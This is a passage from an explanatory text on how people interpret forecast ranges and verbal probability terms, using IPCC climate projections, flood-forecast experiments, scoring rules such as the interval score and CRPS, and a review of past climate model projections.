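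Someone who imagines a flat distribution assumes that values at the edges of a "very likely" range are as likely as those at its centre, but on a bell curve they are only about a quarter as likely. For example, in the projection of 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5 °C), the values from 2.4 to 3.1 °C, halfway from the central estimate to each edge, make up half of the range. Their total probability is 45% under a flat distribution and 59% under a bell curve stretched to fit the longer upper side.

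In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested whether the shape people imagine depends on the probability attached to the range. They gave 200 psychology students the average yearly rainfall of four fictional towns, each with a range. In one case, the average was 30 inches and there was a 95% chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of it. The students then estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, taking no more than 15 to 20 seconds for each answer.

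All four ranges described nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches, so the correct answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%. For each of the 194 students who gave usable answers, Rinne and Mazzocco worked out which of three shapes best fitted those answers.

| Stated probability | Range around the average | Bell curve fits best | Sharper peak fits best | Flat distribution fits best |
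|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | ±7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | ±10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | ±12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 |

Almost half of the students gave answers closest to a flat distribution when they saw a 95% range, but only a sixth did so with a 60% range. With three answers per student, all three shapes usually fitted well, so the classification of any one student is unreliable. The difference between the two ranges across the whole group is more convincing.

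Many students seem to have scaled the probability in proportion to the width of the range. Six inches is half of 12, and half of 95% is 47.5%. At the 95% level, students in the "flat" group put the chance of being within 6 inches at about 48% on average, which was 20 percentage points too low.

Students who did well on a maths test were more prone to this mistake. At the 95% level, a flat distribution best fitted the answers of 52% of the highest scorers and 35% of the lowest. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that numerate people fall back on a proportional calculation when they have no feeling for the quantities. It is hard to develop a feeling for the edges of a 95% range because few people have much experience of such rare outcomes.

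This seems to contradict Dieckmann and colleagues, who found that more numerate people were more likely to imagine a bell curve. But the high scorers in the rainfall experiment also gave bell-curve answers at least as often as the others, imagined a sharp peak less often, and were slightly more accurate overall. The experiment also required quick estimates, which may have encouraged people to use simple proportions.

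### How beliefs about climate change affect the reading

A range without further explanation fits many distributions, so readers can choose one that suits their opinions. Dieckmann and three colleagues tested this in 2017 with a range for the rise in average global temperature. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people who were more accepting of climate change tended to imagine a bell curve or a distribution in which the higher values were more likely, while those who were less accepting tended to imagine a flat distribution or one in which the lower values were more likely.

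Readers can picture the same range very differently. Suppose three people see only the range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C and assume that warming must fall inside it. The first thinks all values are equally likely. The second thinks the likelihood rises steadily from zero at the lower edge to a maximum at the upper edge. The third thinks it falls steadily from a maximum at the lower edge to zero at the upper edge.

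| Imagined distribution | Average warming | Chance of more than 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Higher values more likely | 3.0 °C | 59% |
| Flat | 2.8 °C | 36% |
| Lower values more likely | 2.6 °C | 13% |

The IPCC's central estimate and edges imply about a 27% chance of warming above 3 °C. Readers who picture the range differently could all quote it correctly and still disagree about whether the world should prepare for 3 °C.

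The two groups in the 2017 study were not necessarily equally wrong. A bell curve is a fair first approximation for many climate ranges, so people who accept climate change may have chosen it partly because they knew more about the subject. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for numeracy and general reasoning ability, but neither of these measures knowledge of climate projections. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which suggests that the range's ambiguity was part of the cause.

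### Why a wide range can seem less certain

A wider range is more likely to contain the outcome, but it can also make the forecaster seem to know less. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments on how people respond to wide and narrow ranges. The 923 participants, who were students in Britain and Norway and paid online workers in the United States, compared forecasts of warming or sea level rise from different teams of scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and another 2.2 to 5.4 °C.

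Across the four experiments that offered a choice besides the wide and narrow ranges, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked which forecast "conveys more uncertainty", most people chose the wide range. When asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, about 40% chose the wide range and 25% the narrow one.

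The range of 1.1 to 6.4 °C includes every value from 2.2 to 5.4 °C, so it is a mistake to choose the narrow range as more likely to be correct. But if both teams give their ranges the same probability, it is reasonable to think that the team with the narrow range knows more. If the probabilities differ, one range may be narrower only because its stated probability is lower, as with the IPCC's two ranges for climate sensitivity.

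The forecasts in these experiments didn't state a probability, so participants couldn't tell which of these explanations applied. In one experiment, they rated the team with the narrow range as slightly more trustworthy and competent. The average ratings were between 3.3 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely the team with the wide range) to 5 (definitely the team with the narrow range).

In a sixth experiment, 105 students at the University of Oslo received explanations of both ways of thinking, with sea level rise ranges of 20 to 60 cm and 30 to 50 cm as examples. The students found it more intuitive to associate wide ranges with uncertainty than with a better chance of being correct, but only by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Numeracy did not affect the preference.

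The meaning of a wide range also depends on what is uncertain. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives the example of a flight. Someone who gives a wide range for the ticket price may know that prices vary a lot, but a wide range for the distance shows ignorance, because the distance is fixed. Similarly, a climate range for a single month is wide largely because months vary, while the end-of-century range is wide mainly because knowledge is limited. Readers may not notice this difference without help. Løhre and colleagues told some participants that the forecasts covered different countries or parts of the world, which would explain a wide range, but this information did not change their answers.

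Teigen still cites experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in which people trusted weather forecasts and climate projections more when they gave a range than when they gave a single number. Stating the range's probability is a better solution than replacing the range with a single number. In a 2018 study that Løhre and colleagues describe, most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability.

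### What readers take "likely" and "very likely" to mean

The IPCC usually states the probability in words, which many readers misunderstand. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. The sentences included a projection that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

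The volunteers' estimates were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Of the 65 who saw no guidelines, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, and 32% gave one entirely below 90%. Only 8% gave a range for "likely" that lay entirely above 66%. Requiring the whole range to lie above the threshold is a strict test, since a single low value is enough to fail it, but the volunteers' best estimates also often fell outside the IPCC's definitions.

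A much larger study gave the same result. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages to eight IPCC sentences. In all 25 samples, people understood the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

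That reading would put the chance of an outcome outside the end-of-century range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C at 30% instead of 10%. If that chance were split evenly between the two sides, readers would expect a 15% chance of more than 3.5 °C and a 15% chance of less than 2.1 °C, each three times the IPCC's figure. But most of the sentences in these studies described events rather than ranges, so readers may interpret the label on a temperature range differently.

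Interpretations also vary between countries and between kinds of event. *Lost in translation* found that the Chinese public's readings of the IPCC's terms differed from the official definitions much more than the British public's did. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that readers of Scottish avalanche forecasts gave "likely" values from below 10% to 100%. Among 19 professional forecasters, 10 took "likely" to mean 50% or less. A 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is high for someone about to cross a slope, which may explain why some forecasters use "likely" for such low probabilities.

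According to earlier research cited in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, readers assign a higher probability to the same expression when it refers to a severe outcome than when it refers to a more neutral one.

### Words that point to the top of a range

Words such as "can" and "could" are not on the IPCC's scale, but Teigen notes that its reports use them repeatedly. These words tend to draw attention to extreme values. Psychologists tested a related word, "possible", by showing people how long a set of batteries had lasted and asking them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". People tended to choose the longest time, which only 5% to 10% of the batteries had reached. Yet when people express "possible" as a probability, they typically choose about 50%.

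Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle reported in 2018 that "can" has the same effect in climate forecasts. A scientist might write that warming "can" reach 3.5 °C because this is the upper edge of the range. If readers treat "can" like "possible", they may think the chance is about even, although the IPCC estimates only about a 5% chance of warming above that value.

"Up to 3.5 °C" gives only the upper edge of the range. As Teigen points out, readers can't tell from a single limit which value is most likely or how wide the range is. The phrase would be equally true of a range centred on 2.7 °C and one centred on 3.3 °C. Teigen also cites evidence that people trust worst-case climate predictions less than complete ranges, so an "up to" figure may exaggerate the risk for some readers and make others doubt the source.

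### Which formats help

Printing the numbers beside the words is the best-tested remedy. In the study of almost 11,000 people, one group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and another saw the definition in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The percentages below are the shares of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions.

| Term | Definitions in a separate table | Definition in the sentence |
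|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

The numbers roughly doubled agreement for the two most extreme terms. But even when people saw "greater than 90%", most of their estimates still fell outside that range.

A separate table of definitions helps much less. In the Illinois experiment, it raised the share of fully correct ranges for the four main terms only from 6% to 14%, although the volunteers could open the table at any time. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of the terms US intelligence analysts use, found that numbers in brackets after each term raised average agreement from 32% to 66%. Definitions that readers had to click on or hover over brought no substantial improvement.

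Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived new limits from how Americans use the words, about 40% of Australian and British estimates agreed with them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's limits. Part of that gain may be because the new categories for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, so more estimates fall inside them. The change would also make new reports hard to compare with old ones, since "very likely" would no longer mean at least 90%.

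Stating uncertainty in numbers seems to have little effect on how uncertain people think a figure is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* compared messages about present-day figures. Messages with verbal statements of uncertainty received an average uncertainty rating of 4.54, compared with 3.70 for numerical statements and 3.72 for a control message. The differences were smaller for messages about the future.

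Readers may still dislike a range of probabilities. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, describe a small focus group on food safety in which five of seven members of the public preferred "about 80% chance" and none preferred a range such as "66–90% chance". This result doesn't measure how well people understood each format. The IPCC also often has no basis for giving a single figure.

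Readers can learn from numbers beside the words how much probability a range contains, but not how that probability is distributed. Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a central estimate made people more likely to imagine a bell curve. A central estimate does not have this effect on everyone. In an older experiment by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, people read that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10. About half thought the highest number was the correct one. They may have been especially cautious because the subject was a health threat.

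A graph of the distribution shows readers its shape. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, simple graphs reduced the differences between the distributions that people imagined. Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher found that people judge probabilities better from violin plots, which are similar to Cumming's cat's eye, and from bars that fade towards the ends than from bar charts with error bars. In a bar chart, people tend to think that values inside the bar are more likely than values outside it that are equally far from its top. None of these graphs would suit a range like the IPCC's 2001 projection of 1.4 to 5.8 °C, which had no distribution to draw.

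Nested ranges could be a compromise between a single range and a full curve. Løhre and colleagues suggest pairing a narrow range with a wide one, so that readers get both a precise forecast and one that is very likely to be correct. They did not test this, and warn that a second range makes a complex message harder to follow. The Bank of England already publishes its forecasts of economic output in fan charts, which show several ranges in different shades.

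The rainfall experiment provides some indirect support for nested ranges. Its students estimated probabilities most accurately from the 75% ranges, and Rinne and Mazzocco recommend that level for general readers. But a 75% range alone leaves out a quarter of the probability, including the outcomes that matter most to someone building a sea wall. The IPCC avoids this problem by nesting its ranges for climate sensitivity, with 2.5 to 4 °C inside 2 to 5 °C. Readers can see that half of the wider range contains at least 66% of the probability, which is more than a flat distribution would put there.

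## Judging a range after the outcome

People tend to judge a forecast by whether the outcome fell inside its range. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments with forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions. Participants mostly treated an outcome inside the range as correctly predicted, even when it was on the edge, and an outcome outside it as wrongly predicted.

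### The same forecast with different edges

In the second experiment, 248 Americans read two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would spread from a river. Geologist A gave a 50% chance that the water would reach between 4 and 7 km. Geologist B gave a 90% chance that it would reach between 2 and 9 km. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. All four distances are outside A's range but inside B's or on its edge. Participants rated A's forecast 3.17 on average and B's 6.06, on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

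The two forecasts are nearly identical. Both ranges are centred on 5.5 km, and on a bell curve their widths imply almost the same standard deviation:

A: 1.5 / 0.674 ≈ 2.2 km

B: 3.5 / 1.645 ≈ 2.1 km

At 8 km, the probability density is about 9.5% per kilometre on A's curve and 9.4% on B's. At 9 km, it is 5.2% on A's and 4.8% on B's. Both curves are symmetric, so the densities at 3 km match those at 8 km, and the densities at 2 km match those at 9 km. A's forecast therefore gave each of the four outcomes a slightly higher probability than B's did. The ratings differed because the geologists drew the edges of their ranges in different places.

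The participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% of them considered B more certain. In the first experiment, where the lava flow forecasts had no percentages, 88% considered the geologist with the narrow range more certain. People used the stated probability to judge how sure a forecaster was, but not whether the forecaster had been right.

The third experiment tested whether the edges of a range or its central estimate mattered more when students judged a forecast. One group of Norwegian students read that a flood would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5 km, and another read that it would reach 5 to 7 km, most likely 6 km. The water reached 8 km, the upper edge of the wide range. This was closer to the narrow forecast's central estimate, but students rated the wide forecast as more correct. Telling some of them that the wide range had a 90% probability and the narrow one 70% made no significant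 difference. If each forecast is treated as a bell curve with those probabilities, 8 km is about 1.2 times as probable under the wide forecast, so a slight preference for it was reasonable. Students with better number skills rated the two forecasts even further apart.

In the fourth experiment, one hydrologist predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm and another that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the single-number forecast fell at each step as the actual rise went from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 cm. Ratings of the range stayed about the same from 40 to 60 cm and dropped only at 70 cm. Students' trust in the second hydrologist followed the same pattern.

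In the fifth experiment, students saw the range of 20 to 60 cm and filled in the rise that one hydrologist would call most likely and the rise that another would say "can" happen. The most common answers were 40 cm for the most likely rise and 60 cm for the rise that "can" happen. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, students still considered the "can" forecast fairly accurate, although the rise was outside the range.

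Teigen and colleagues think it debatable whether people are wrong to count every outcome in a range as an equal success. Doing so has some merit, because a town prepared for a flood reaching up to 9 km is safe whether the water stops at 6 km or 9 km. But it is an arbitrary way to judge the forecaster, because the range's edges depend on the probability the forecaster chose to state.

The same could happen with the IPCC's very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C for the end of the century. If each side of that range is half of a bell curve, it implies a 66% range of about 2.4 to 3.2 °C. Warming of 3.4 °C would then make the IPCC look wrong only to readers who had seen the narrower range.

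### How often a range should miss

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 90% range was well drawn, because even a good range misses one time in ten. Statisticians therefore check coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome, over many forecasts. If a forecaster's 90% ranges never miss in a long series, they are too wide. If each range independently had a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the probability of 50 hits in a row would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

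A short record is much weaker evidence of whether a forecaster's ranges are accurate. If ten independent ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the probability that all ten do is 35%, and the probability that seven or fewer do is 7%. A forecaster who claims 90% but whose ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight hits out of ten. After 100 ranges, the accurate forecaster would usually have between 84 and 96 hits and the overconfident one between 61 and 79, so they would be easy to tell apart.

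A forecaster can also achieve perfect coverage without knowing anything. Someone could predict on nine days that the next day's temperature will be between −100 and 100 °C, and on the tenth that it will be between 200 and 201 °C. Nine of the ten ranges will contain the temperature, matching the 90% label, but none of the ranges is useful.

Nested ranges allow a stricter check. If a forecaster gives a 50% range inside a 90% range each time, about 50 of 100 outcomes should fall in the inner range, 40 between the inner and outer edges, and 10 outside. A forecaster with 20 outcomes in the inner range and 70 between the edges would pass the simple check, which counts only the 90 outcomes inside the 90% range, but would fail the stricter one because the inner range should have held about 50. The ranking test that Annan and Hargreaves applied to climate models works in the same way, counting how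 often observations fall at each position among the ranked model results.

### A score for width and misses

The interval score rewards a forecaster for narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, split so that α/2 lies beyond each edge, the score is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance outside the range

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the range or on its edge. A lower score is better here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treated higher scores as better, but that most later work does the reverse.

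For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each kilometre by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. Suppose two geologists each give a 90% range, one of 2 to 9 km and the other of 4 to 7 km.

| Range | Flood reaches 6 km | Flood reaches 8 km | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 km | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 to 7 km | 3 | 3 + 20 × 1 = 23 | 13 |

The narrow range scores better if the flood reaches 6 km, because it was right and more informative. It scores much worse if the flood reaches 8 km, because the outcome falls outside a 90% range by a third of the range's width. If every flood reached either 6 or 8 km, the narrow range would have the better average score as long as fewer than one flood in five reached 8 km. If it had been presented as a 50% range, as in the experiment, the penalty would have been 4 per kilometre instead of 20.

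The factor 2/α may look arbitrary, but it is what makes honesty the best strategy. Imagine raising the upper edge of a 90% range by a tiny amount. This always adds that amount to the width. It saves 20 times that amount whenever the outcome is above the edge. The cost and the saving balance when

20 × probability above the edge = 1

which means a probability of 5%. If the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 5%, raising the edge improves the expected score, and if it is less than 5%, lowering the edge does. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters cannot expect to improve it by stating something other than what they believe.

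For example, if the distance that floods reach follows a bell curve centred on 5.5 km, with 90% of its probability between 2 and 9 km, then a range of 2 to 9 km would average a score of 8.8 over many floods. A range of 4 to 7 km, which would contain about half the outcomes, would average 15.1. A range of 0 to 11 km, which would contain 99%, would average 11.1. The score therefore penalises both ranges that are too narrow and ranges that are too wide.

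The interval score changes gradually at the edge of the range, unlike the participants' ratings, which dropped suddenly. A flood of 9.05 km gives the wide range a score of 8 instead of 7. But the score does not depend on where an outcome falls inside the range, so floods of 5.5 km and 9 km both score 7.

### Scores for a whole distribution

A score can distinguish a typical outcome from one at the edge only if it uses the whole probability distribution. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is the ratio used earlier to compare a fair coin with a loaded one.

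The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast with the outcome at every possible threshold. The forecast gives a probability that the flood will stop short of 3 km, another for 4 km, and so on. If the flood reaches 8 km, the ideal probability is 0 for every threshold up to 8 km and 1 for every threshold above it. The CRPS squares the difference between the forecast and ideal probabilities at each threshold and adds up the squares along the whole scale, which gives a result in kilometres.

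The table shows all three scores for the bell curve with a 90% range of 2 to 9 km. Lower is better for each score.

| Flood reaches | Interval score | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 km (centre) | 7 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 km | 7 | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| 8 km | 7 | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| 9 km (edge) | 7 | 3.03 | 2.39 |
| 10 km | 27 | 3.91 | 3.33 |

The logarithmic score and the CRPS get steadily worse as the outcome moves away from the centre of the range, with no jump at the edge. When the flood reached 8 km, the two geologists in the experiment had almost equal logarithmic scores, 2.35 for A and 2.36 for B.

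The two scores can still disagree. The logarithmic score uses only the density at the outcome, and becomes infinite if the forecaster gave that outcome no probability. The CRPS rewards probability placed close to the outcome. For a single-number forecast, it equals the size of the error. A forecast of just 5.5 km would score 2.5 for a flood of 8 km, compared with 1.55 for the bell curve, because the bell curve allowed for longer distances.

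Applying either score to a published climate range requires assuming a shape for the distribution, because the edges alone don't determine it. The interval score needs only the two edges and the probability beyond each one, which the IPCC specified for its end-of-century projection. The range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C would score 1.4, its width, if warming were 2.8 °C or 3.4 °C, and 1.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.4 if warming were 3.6 °C.

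### Why experts' ranges are often too narrow

The ranges people estimate from their own knowledge usually turn out to be much too narrow. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) was among the first studies of how well untrained people estimate uncertain quantities and whether they can learn to do it better. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), 90% ranges in that study and later ones typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time, and attempts to correct this have had modest success.

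Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. When Russo and Schoemaker asked professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields, the professionals' 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the right answer only 40% to 60% of the time. Russo and Schoemaker also describe an American manufacturer that planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

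To compare experts with novices, McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges contained the answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts' ranges were better centred, which should have captured more answers, but they were also narrower, which cancelled the gain. Another group of students predicted that the experts' ranges would contain the answer about 75% of the time.

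Professional auditors did better in one older study, where their 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained them in probability and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to attribute the result to their knowledge of auditing.

One explanation is that people hardly adjust a range to the stated probability. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people gave ranges of nearly the same width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence. When asked how sure they were of their supposed 90% ranges, people sometimes said 50% or less. On a bell curve, a range that contains 50% of outcomes must become about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674) to contain 90%. A range of 4 to 7 km would have to become roughly 2 to 9 km.

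The wording of the question also affects how wide a range people give. Teigen and Jørgensen suggest asking for the lower and upper limits separately to get wider ranges. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they estimated its two ends separately.

Experts may also prefer narrow ranges because they are more useful. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* gives the example of a house that sells for $525,000. A buyer would probably rather have had an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, than one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it. In an experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, participants learned that the air distance from Chicago to New York is 713 miles. About 90% of them preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles to one of 700 to 1,500 miles, even though only the second contains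 the true distance. They were choosing the estimate they liked better, whereas participants in the flood experiments were rating correctness.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues on these grounds that it is often sensible to trade accuracy for information. A guest who says "between 5 and 8" when asked about dinner will almost certainly be right, but the host would rather hear "5:30ish". A commenter replied that nobody has to use 90% ranges in daily life, and that researchers want wider ranges only when they have asked for 90% ones. The commenter seems right. A narrow range is harmless if it is labelled correctly, but a planner who mistakes a 50% range for a 90% one will find the outcome outside it five times as often as expected.

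Forecasters therefore face opposite pressures. A narrow range makes them look more knowledgeable before the event, as Løhre and colleagues also found with climate forecasts, but a wide range makes them look more accurate afterwards. Forecasters making projections for 2100 will not be around to be judged on the outcome, so they mainly face pressure to give narrow ranges.

These studies don't show that the IPCC's ranges have only 50% coverage. The volunteers answered dozens of questions from memory, whereas the IPCC combines many lines of evidence and has its ranges reviewed. It has also at times treated the middle 90% of model results as only a "likely" range. But the IPCC still relies partly on expert judgement, so the studies are a reason to check past projections against what happened.

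### The record of past climate projections

The most systematic check of this kind is the review of older models that Murphy cited in his criticism of Hansen. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from individual papers and 3 from the first three IPCC reports. It compared each projection with what happened from its publication to 2017, or to the last year it covered.

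A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

To separate a model's response from errors in the assumed forcing, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming went with a given rise in forcing:

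implied response = 3.7 × warming / rise in forcing from human activity

The 3.7 is the assumed forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the world warms by 0.5 °C, the implied response to a doubling is 1.85 °C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than predicting no warming scores 0. For a single trend, the score is roughly one minus the error as a share of the observed warming. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 warmed about 54% too fast, which would give 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the published 0.48.

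| Projection | Period tested | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (low) | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
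| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Correcting for forcing improved the match with observations for some projections and worsened it for others. Hansen's middle scenario had assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. The scenario projected 1.54 times the observed warming, and dividing that by 1.27 leaves a response about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Mitchell's projection matched the observed temperatures well before the correction, but its implied response to forcing was too high.

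Several projections from the 1970s owed part of their success to errors that cancelled out. They left out the delay caused by the oceans, so the air warmed immediately in response to forcing, which made the response too strong. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Comparing only the projected and observed temperatures would not have revealed either error.

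The forcing correction can mislead when forcing levels off. In Hansen's low scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the planet keeps warming for some time. Dividing that delayed warming by a small rise in forcing makes the model look too sensitive, even though the same model passed in the middle scenario.

The average skill score was 0.69 with and without the correction. "No warming" is an easy baseline to beat for a projection published in 2001, when the world had been warming for decades. It was more plausible in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had recently been cooling, so the early projections deserve more credit for beating it.

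This record is good evidence that climate models have captured the main relationship between forcing and warming, and Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically warmed too fast or too slowly. However, the review compared warming trends and did not check coverage, which would mean counting how often observations fell inside ranges published with a stated probability. Projections can have accurate central estimates and still have ranges that are too narrow or too wide.

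### Why one planet gives few tests

All 17 projections were tested on the same planet over much the same years, so they don't provide 17 independent tests. Most of the test periods include the 1990s, and most end in 2017, just after a strong El Niño. At most two of the periods can be chosen without overlap, for instance 1970–2000 and 2001–2017. A decade that was unusually warm by chance would therefore improve or worsen the results of many projections at once.

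Using each year as a separate test does not solve the problem, because temperatures persist. If a fraction φ of each year's departure from the trend carries over into the next, as in the AR(1) noise model, n years contain about as much information on the average departure as

n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent years. If half of the departure carries over, 30 years count as only ten.

Model errors persist even longer than the weather does. If a projection misses because its climate sensitivity is too high, it will tend to miss in the same direction in 2040, 2060 and 2100. Ten ranges from one projection could therefore all contain their outcomes or all miss them.

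This greatly weakens the evidence from a good record. Suppose that a forecaster's 90% ranges have either the stated 90% chance of containing the outcome or only a 50% chance, and that ten ranges in a row contain it. If the ten are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the honest label is

0.9¹⁰ / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 357

If the ten always succeed or fail together, they count as one test, and the ratio is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Climate projections fall between these extremes.

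Another problem with short periods is that almost any projection passes. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because the uncertainties over 2007–2017 were too large to draw useful conclusions. Even for the 2001 projection, the uncertainty range for the skill score ran from 0.15, hardly better than predicting no change, to 0.98, almost perfect. The comparisons of 1998–2012 and 2011–2025 had the same weakness.

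Weather forecasters can check thousands of ranges in a few months. The IPCC's likely range for 2016–2035 will give one final result after 2035, and its very likely range for 2021–2040 will give another after 2040, but the two periods share 15 of their 20 years. Simulations of the past climate offer further tests, though these are not always independent. Models can also be tested on rainfall, sea ice and regional temperatures, but a model's errors in these are often related to its error in global temperature.
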